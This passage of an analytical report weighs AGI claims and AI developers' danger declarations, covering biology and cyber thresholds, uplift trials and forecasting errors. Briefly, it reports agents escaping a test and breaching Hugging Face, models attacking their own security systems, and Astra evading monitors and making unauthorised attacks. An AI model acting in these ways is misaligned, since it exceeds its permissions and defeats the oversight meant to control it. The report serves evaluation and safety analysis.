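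| DeepMind's levels, "competent" | At least equals the median skilled adult at most such tasks | Probably premature |
| Marcus and Brundage | Can do eight of ten listed tasks | Premature |
| Huang's definition of March 2026 | Can create a $1 billion company | Unresolved |

The charter is the fairest standard for judging Brockman's claim, since his own company wrote it in 2018. It says "most" economically valuable work, as quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026). Forlini paraphrases it as covering *all* such work, which is a much higher bar.

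Astra doesn't meet even the lower one. It matched professionals on only about 21% of freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and much paid work, such as nursing and building, requires a body. OpenAI has its own test of economically valuable work, GDPval, but TechRepublic points out that the launch materials omitted it. The charter refers to "systems", so OpenAI could reasonably count other models too. Counting them wouldn't make the claim true, because the best score on the index two months later was only 41.3%.

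The definition is open to criticism. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward affect which work counts as valuable. A change in the labour market could therefore move the threshold even if the AI did not change. OpenAI has also defined AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at what, and with which tools.

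*Levels of AGI*, which DeepMind researchers published in November 2023, rates how good a system is separately from how broad it is, instead of giving a single yes or no. A general system is "emerging" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person at non-physical tasks, "competent" at the median of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" at the 99th. The paper rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI, so by that standard AGI already existed almost three years before the announcements about Astra.

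The evidence on the "competent" level is less direct. If judges compared the work of two equally good professionals, they should rate each one's work as at least equal to the other's at least half the time. A system at the professional median should therefore score at least 50% on the Remote Labor Index, and Astra scored 21%. This counts against Astra, but freelance projects are only one kind of mental work. Astra's near-perfect result on the ARC-AGI-3 games doesn't show whether it matches professionals at other kinds, because the people in that comparison were members of the public, not skilled workers.

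The ten tasks come from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. If AI systems can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Marcus and Brundage drew the list from two essays, one on criteria for AGI and one on matching leading humans. The tasks are:

- following a new film, including when to laugh
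- understanding a new novel beyond its literal text
- writing short biographies without inventing facts
- learning almost any new video game within hours
- writing legal briefs without inventing cases
- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- writing Pulitzer-calibre books
- writing Oscar-calibre screenplays
- making Nobel-calibre discoveries
- turning any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

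Astra comes closest on the last task, because of its work on the Navier–Stokes proof. Its ARC-AGI-3 score is partial evidence on the video game task, although those games are small. But a system that did all seven tasks that don't mention a prize would still be one task short, and would have to produce a book, screenplay or discovery at the level of a major prize. Nobody has shown that Astra can do this. The Navier–Stokes proof might count as such a discovery for the bet, which covers any AI system, but it would not count for Astra. Marcus's first reaction, which gleem posted on a physics forum in *On Progress Toward AGI*, was that he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks.

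Failing Marcus and Brundage's test is weak evidence against general intelligence, because nearly every person would fail it too. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. Passing would be strong evidence of general intelligence, and Marcus and Brundage claimed no more than that for eight successes.

Huang's March definition is the fairest standard to judge him by, but nobody has tried to measure the ability it describes. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory create a billion-dollar business. He said this would remain "a hypothetical" until an agent builds one or a person does so alone with a model.

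An ordinary reader probably has none of these definitions in mind and takes "AGI has arrived" to mean that a machine can now do roughly whatever mental work a normal adult can. The Remote Labor Index requires more than that, and ARC-AGI-3 covers too little. A broad comparison of Astra with typical adults would come nearest to settling whether the claim is true in this sense, and without one the question remains open.

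### Scholars for and against

Some scholars think AGI arrived long before Astra. In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued that generality is what matters. They compared language models to ENIAC, a 1940s computer that was slow and unreliable but could run any kind of calculation. In *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego argued that general intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either. Semafor reported that the physicist credited with inventing the term AGI also said this spring that it was already here.

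The opponents make two different objections. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales thinks the claim is false. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Johnson thinks nobody can yet say whether the claim is true, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. In this report's terms, Walsh's verdict is "premature" and Johnson's is "unresolved". Marcus was closer to Johnson when he replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

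Walsh is probably right that such failures exist, but a few of them wouldn't refute Chen's argument, since people also fail at tasks that are trivial for machines. Their number matters, and so does whether they involve an ability that general intelligence needs. Memory is the most important candidate for such an ability. *A Definition of AGI* identifies long-term memory storage as a critical weakness of the models it tested. The Stratechery interviewer likewise suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training. Brockman answered that it makes no difference whether a system stores what it learns inside the network or in written notes, as long as it adapts to what people need.

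That disagreement is partly testable. Researchers could have a system with notes do an unfamiliar job for several weeks and compare its improvement with a new employee's. If it improved as much, Brockman would have a good case that notes are enough.

The overall score also depends on how the area scores are combined. A plain average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, so a system with 100% in nine areas and 0% in memory would average 90%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give the same system zero. People who say AGI is here tend to let strengths offset weaknesses, while their opponents are more likely to treat a severe weakness in one area as disqualifying.

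The economist Basil Halperin looks for evidence in interest rates instead. He told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about a point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Investors who expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year would therefore push real rates close to 10%. But he cites research that found long-term US government bond yields have fallen slightly, on average, around major model releases. This is decent evidence that investors don't expect explosive economic growth soon, but they could be wrong, and a system could match an ordinary adult without causing such growth.

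Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He also said that it was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it would not matter. He is right about the definition, but a declaration used to matter considerably because a contract depended on it.

### The contract that depended on AGI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", which implied that it would not license later ones. Willison traces the two companies' later attempts to define this limit precisely, beginning in 2023 with the $100 billion profit test described earlier.

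A profit figure is easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it doesn't measure how general a system is. A narrow system with no competitors could earn $100 billion, and a general one might earn less if rivals with similar systems drove prices down, as Halperin thinks could happen to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Under the October 2025 arrangement for an expert panel to verify AGI, Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI. Its access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The 2030 deadline limited what either company could lose over those methods if the panel was wrong or couldn't agree.

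The panel arrangement lasted about six months. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and process were unchanged. Two months later they dropped AGI from their terms, leaving Microsoft with a non-exclusive licence until 2032 and payments from OpenAI until 2030, subject to a total cap.

Brockman confirmed the change at the Astra briefing. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Between October and April, a formal declaration would have required outside experts to decide what AGI meant and whether OpenAI had built it.

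Fundraising and share prices may still depend on such statements in less formal ways. Walsh argues that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. The company, valued at more than $852 billion, is preparing to sell shares to the public. On the first trading day after Huang's post, shares in CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Luria attributed the rise to Astra putting OpenAI back in the lead, so it may have had little to do with the word AGI.

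## Checking developers' declarations that a model has become dangerous

OpenAI's contracts no longer depend on the word AGI, but a declaration that a model has become dangerous can still delay a release, lock users out of a product or stop a training run. Outsiders find these declarations harder to check than test scores because nobody can run the decisive experiment, such as asking volunteers to make a biological weapon or letting a model attack a real power station. Developers instead run safer tests and infer the danger from the results.

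In the table, the narrow reading is what each developer reported from its own tests, and the broad reading is the danger an ordinary reader would infer.

| Declaration | Narrow reading | Verdict | Broad reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Writes text good enough to mislead readers | Accurate | Publishing it would do serious harm | Premature, no crossing date |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests can't rule out significant help with weapons | Accurate | Gives people with basic training significant help with weapons | Unresolved |
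| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Tests can't rule out meaningful help for novices | Accurate | Gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons | Unresolved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Finds and exploits unknown software flaws by itself | Accurate | Breaks into well-defended organisations by itself | Unresolved |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Broke through the defences of a browser and an operating system by itself | Accurate | Does the same to many well-protected critical systems | Unresolved |

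### How test scores become a declaration

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses that model against "critical capability levels". The three companies' procedures are similar, and Astra's biology rating in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good example of them.

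OpenAI starts from a possible disaster and considers what currently prevents it. In biology, it thinks a lack of hands-on laboratory skill stops many would-be attackers. A model therefore reaches its High threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI chooses tests of laboratory knowledge and gives each one a cut-off, usually the score of a strong expert. It runs the model with prompts and tools meant to bring out its full ability. Staff weigh the scores together with outside tests, without a formula for turning them into a rating. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on the safeguards, and the company's leaders decide whether these are sufficient.

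Astra's scores on the four tests for the High level were:

| Test | Cut-off | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that comes from experience | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI reports that Astra exceeded three of the four cut-offs. Astra would have failed the third test if OpenAI had counted its 16 refusals, out of 60 questions, as wrong answers. OpenAI counted them as correct, which is reasonable for an upper limit, since a model that refuses may still know the answer. Without the refusals, Astra got 38 out of 44 right, or 86%, which is also a pass. But OpenAI believes two of the three tests Astra passed may be saturated, and it is considering retiring them.

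A developer that says a model *has crossed* a threshold needs evidence that the model can do the dangerous thing. It can say that a crossing *cannot be ruled out* whenever it lacks convincing evidence that the model can't. Poor tests make this second statement easier to justify, much as careless raters made human parity in translation easier to reach. Once every new model passes a test, the test can no longer show that any of them is below the threshold.

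The system card's summary says that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology, but the detailed section says that OpenAI is treating the model as High as a precaution and that laboratory studies may change this conclusion. A journalist who read only the summary would report that Astra had crossed the threshold, though OpenAI has not established this.

### GPT-2 and the nine-month release

In February 2019, before any developer had a safety framework, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued any text a user gave it. OpenAI published a small version and withheld the full one, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It listed fake news, impersonation and automated spam among the possible uses. The Guardian's headline was *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators*.

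OpenAI's evidence about GPT-2 consisted mostly of samples of its writing. The most famous, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, was the best of ten attempts. OpenAI estimated that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November 2019. By then, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's articles. The full version averaged 6.91 out of 10, so it could write text that people believed, but a version less than a quarter of its size, public since May, had scored 6.07. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

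The narrow claim was therefore accurate, but the broad one was premature, because the full GPT-2 model has been free to download for seven years and nobody has traced serious harm to it. Harm from fake text is hard to trace, so this isn't proof. But much better free models soon replaced GPT-2, leaving little reason to misuse it.

OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The staged release delayed public access to the full model for only a limited time. In August 2019, two young researchers from Brown University published their own copy, which they had trained using about $50,000 of cloud computing.

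### Two precautionary declarations about biology

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. These safeguards apply to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed that threshold, but that it could not clearly rule this out as it had for every earlier model.

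Part of the evidence came from an uplift trial, in which some people work with a model and others with only the internet. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those without a model scored 25% on average and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would add minimal risk and a ratio of five would add a lot of risk. The result was below 2.8, but so close that Anthropic didn't want to rely on it.

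In response, Anthropic added classifiers (smaller models that check conversations) to block help with such weapons. It also tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For example, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, which would slow a thief copying them.

OpenAI made a similar declaration on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a web browser and other software. It treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests, monitored conversations for dangerous biology and banned accounts that broke the rules.

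Both companies reported their uncertainty honestly, so their declarations are accurate when read narrowly. Headlines saying that these models could help amateurs make bioweapons went further than either company had.

### Trials of whether models help novices

The early uplift trials found little effect. In January 2024 OpenAI published one with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students, in which half of the participants could use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. That month, the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model. Both trials used models too old to settle whether the models of mid-2025 were dangerous.

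Two trials published in February 2026 are more relevant, with differing results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also attempted. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available.

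The other trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, took place in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices a series of practical tasks representing the main steps in building a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 novices with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

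With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. The results on individual tasks are more informative. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. It grew cells successfully 69% of the time, compared with 55% for the group without models, though this difference just missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

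Models in 2025 therefore seem to have helped novices much more with problems on a computer than with laboratory work. This counts against the broad claims, particularly OpenAI's, because OpenAI considers laboratory skill a main bottleneck. But the interval includes effects larger than a doubling, and a benefit of that size might matter to an attacker with months to practise. The broad claims remain unresolved for both models.

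Nearly 14 months after the launch of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still described Astra's High rating in biology as precautionary. The results were clearer for the Critical level, which concerns helping experts with new threats. Astra fell short of the cut-off on all four of OpenAI's current tests for that level. For instance, it scored 0.42, against a cut-off of 0.75, at predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals. OpenAI calls these cut-offs preliminary.

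### Claude Mythos Preview and a restricted release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. It said that AI models had become better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. As evidence, it reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software so they could fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's safety framework didn't require this restriction, so the declaration rested on the company's judgement rather than a formal threshold.

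The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model.

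These results support the narrow claim, but the simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. Because of the test's limits, AISI couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems, and the broad claim remains unresolved.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon complicated the case for withholding Mythos. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it was the second model to finish the simulated attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average scores on AISI's expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 no higher than High and launched it. The two models therefore had about the same ability, but only one was treated by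 its developer as too dangerous for general release. The companies may have had different levels of confidence in their safeguards, which can justify different decisions about equally capable models.

In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 significantly outperformed that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or a new, faster trend.

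Restricting one model delays attackers only until they can get an equivalent. AISI later found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months. If that gap also applied to Mythos, attackers would be able to get an open-weight equivalent sometime between August and November 2026. The two researchers from Brown had needed six months to catch up with GPT-2.

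### Astra from 7 August to 3 September

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Hardened systems are those with extra defences.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It had been running the latest tests for only a few days. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools and monitored its reasoning during training and testing. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher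 at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, 2026).

OpenAI had a recent reason for caution. During a cyber test, agents running on other OpenAI models had escaped and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this only a week later. It then paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to secure its systems. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also began rewriting its framework. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing it needs.

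On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) changed "cannot rule out" to "meets". Four days earlier, the company had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, after putting the new security requirements in place. It also announced that it would restrict access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

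OpenAI released the model on 3 September. The limit greatly reduced what ordinary users could do. The standard version completed 2.4% of tasks that asked it to demonstrate that a software flaw was exploitable, while the version for approved defenders completed 92%.

The evidence for the firm rating came from automated tests and from long experiments supervised by experts. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that information about those flaws was in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different old flaw in the same software, which it reproduced from its training data. OpenAI therefore made a new test from flaws that became known after the training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during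 the test.

In the supervised experiments, experts gave Astra a goal and ordinary research tools but no advice. It broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version. Astra did so in another 12 hours. In a separate experiment, it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

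The security company Irregular got a more mixed result. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model met 86 of 226 goals involving attacks on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in databases and phones. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

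Differences in elicitation may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI ran Astra at very high reasoning effort with web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. The two may also have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI withheld the names of its targets to protect the targets' users, so outsiders cannot compare the tests.

The narrow claim about the browser and the operating system is accurate. Astra's abilities were already alarming in early August, so the announcement probably came within a month of the crossing. The broad claim is unresolved. The threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, which two successes don't establish and Irregular's result makes doubtful. The second condition could also justify the rating, but OpenAI's published experiments targeted single products, not whole defended organisations.

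A dangerous model can also do harm without a malicious user. In OpenAI's tests, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of simulations, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra better aligned than Sol, but acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to. On 28 September AISI reported that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. This behaviour makes Astra's abilities more worrying but doesn't affect the rating, which concerns what the model can do.

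### A wrong claim can still be a right decision

A precautionary declaration is both a claim about a model and a decision to act. The two need to be judged separately, because taking precautions against an unlikely danger can be right even when the danger turns out not to exist.

To take invented figures, suppose that safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $5 billion of harm if a model were dangerous. They are worth buying if the chance of danger is above 1%, since 1% of $5 billion is $50 million. A developer that declares a model dangerous and buys the safeguards whenever the chance is 5% would be making good decisions, even though about 19 of every 20 declarations would be about models that weren't dangerous. A high rate of false alarms therefore doesn't by itself prove that a developer is too cautious.

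By this standard, withholding GPT-2 was defensible. OpenAI didn't know how people would use the model, and it lost little by staging the release. Critics replied that the delay kept other researchers from checking the work, and that a false alarm would make people less likely to believe the next warning. The second problem is real, but nobody has measured it. The case for ASL-3 is stronger because the possible harm was much greater and the classifiers did not affect most uses of Opus 4.

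One objection is that this reasoning could excuse any false alarm. If nobody misuses a model, the safeguards may have worked or the danger may never have existed. Later events therefore can't fully settle whether a particular decision was right.

Developers' declarations would be easier to check if they included probabilities. If a developer gave each of ten models a 20% chance of being dangerous, about two should turn out to be dangerous, and a very different count would show poor judgement. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attached a probability to its 2025 declaration. Without one, a scorer can still check whether the company described its evidence fairly, whether the burden was proportionate and whether the company kept looking for an answer. OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a firm rating for Astra in 25 days, but neither it nor anyone else has settled the question in biology.

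### Statements that the risk is low

Developers also declare that their models are *not* dangerous, and a mistake here may do more harm than a false alarm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, judged that as of July there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend. It based this on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

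METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

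The statement is probably true of the July models, but Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. The reason for agreeing with it matters as much as the agreement, because limited ability protects people only until the next models arrive.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, published reviews are a biased sample when companies can veto them, because readers never see the blocked ones.

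A second review, in November, came closer to finding a threshold crossing that a developer had missed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI doing AI research was low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR had seen extensive private data this time. Readers can't check its conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who had seen all of it.

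### Google DeepMind on AI that speeds up AI research

Google DeepMind made two statements about the same threshold within two months, and they seem to conflict. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. The new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, senior DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains.

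According to figures given with the October statement, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If AI did the other 12% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 88% of the original time, a speed-up of about 14%. The real speed-up in coding could be larger, because AI also helps with changes that people steer. But faster coding doesn't shorten the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish.

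Both statements could be true. AI may contribute a lot to each new model while progress continues at its old rate, if improvements are also becoming harder to find. Kavukcuoglu may have been describing how much AI contributes, while the October report measured whether progress had accelerated. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or an executive may speak more freely in an interview than a company does in a formal report.

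The October statement is the better one to score because it includes what the company measured. On that evidence, AI had not yet significantly accelerated Google DeepMind's progress. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about Astra in September, rating it below High for self-improvement even though it fixed 32 of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve. Kavukcuoglu's remark would become testable if Google DeepMind published the same index again and estimated how much of any acceleration came from AI's own work and how much from extra computing power.

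## Finding thresholds that were crossed before anyone announced them

METR suspected that Anthropic's models had already passed an early warning threshold, although nobody had announced a crossing. A catalogue of announcements includes premature claims, which are eventually corrected, but it omits crossings that nobody announced. If an announcement follows later, it tends to look timely because the announcer dates the ability from the day somebody noticed it. Only a later test of an older model would show that the crossing happened earlier, and few people run such tests.

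Some of the missing cases can still be found. Comparing forecasts with results shows where AI reached a level long before people expected it. Users and researchers sometimes discover abilities in models that have been on sale for months. An outside test or internal record may also predate the official statement.

### Crossings that came sooner than expected

Large forecasting errors suggest where people are likely to have recognized an ability late, because they rarely test for one they think is ten years away. A wrong forecast doesn't always lead to a late announcement, though. AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol surprised experts but was reported the same day.

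In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed that a machine would need another ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two years later. The best-known survey of AI researchers, often wrongly cited as a second failed forecast about Go, ran in mid-2016, after Lee's defeat. It asked when AI would beat the best players after training on only as many games as they play in a lifetime, which AlphaGo hadn't done.

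Forecasts about benchmarks are easier to score. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022, but the best systems scored 50.3% and about 68%. The forecasters hadn't expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025.

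The 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. Had it appeared a day later, the forecasters' error in percentage points would have been much smaller, but they would still have been wrong about the date by three years. They overestimated progress on one test, which measured image recognition under deliberate attack.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people, including specialists in the subject and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests), when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did so in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had put the chance of gold by then at 2.3% and the specialists at 8.6%. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians as shocked too.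 Some who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began trying them only after the result, so they may have overlooked earlier abilities.

The superforecasters also gave low probabilities to the scores that AI reached on MATH (9.3%), MMLU (7.2%) and a reading test called QuALITY (20.1%). If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the specialists'. These figures exaggerate the surprise, because the outcomes were not independent and one better model can raise every score, but they do show that the specialists were less wrong. The participants expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

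The newest panels made similar mistakes. Between August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A straight line between the last two reaches 50% in about 2037, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026. Some of the error may come from the question, because many of the more doubtful forecasters pointed out that the prize rules require a two-year wait, and they may have been predicting the award instead of the proof. The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered, and that question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

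Forecasters had the least excuse for misjudging when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters still expected a proof in 2035 one week before it arrived.

| Threshold | Forecast by | Expected | Reached | AI arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World chess champion beaten | Herbert Simon, 1957 | By 1967 | May 1997 | 30 years later |
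| Top Go professional beaten | Rémi Coulom, 2014 | About 2024 | March 2016 | 8 years sooner |
| Half of MATH solved | Contest forecasters, 2021 | June 2025 | June 2022 | 3 years sooner |
| Olympiad gold | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | July 2025 | 10 years sooner |
| Olympiad gold | Specialists, 2022 | 2030 | July 2025 | 5 years sooner |
| Millennium Prize Problem | LEAP experts, 2025 | About 2037 | September 2026 | About 11 years sooner |
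| Riemann hypothesis | Forecasters, November 2026 | 2035 | November 2026 | 8–9 years sooner |

The table includes Simon's forecast because the direction of error has changed. Muehlhauser (2016), a history of AI predictions, puts the peak of hype between 1956 and 1973. Even then the famous optimists were not typical. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, about three quarters expected human-level machines to take more than 20 years. Muehlhauser also warns that collections of old forecasts are unreliable samples, since about 70% of the 65 forecasts in one well-known set came from three small groups. The table is an unreliable sample too, because people remember the forecasts that missed badly.

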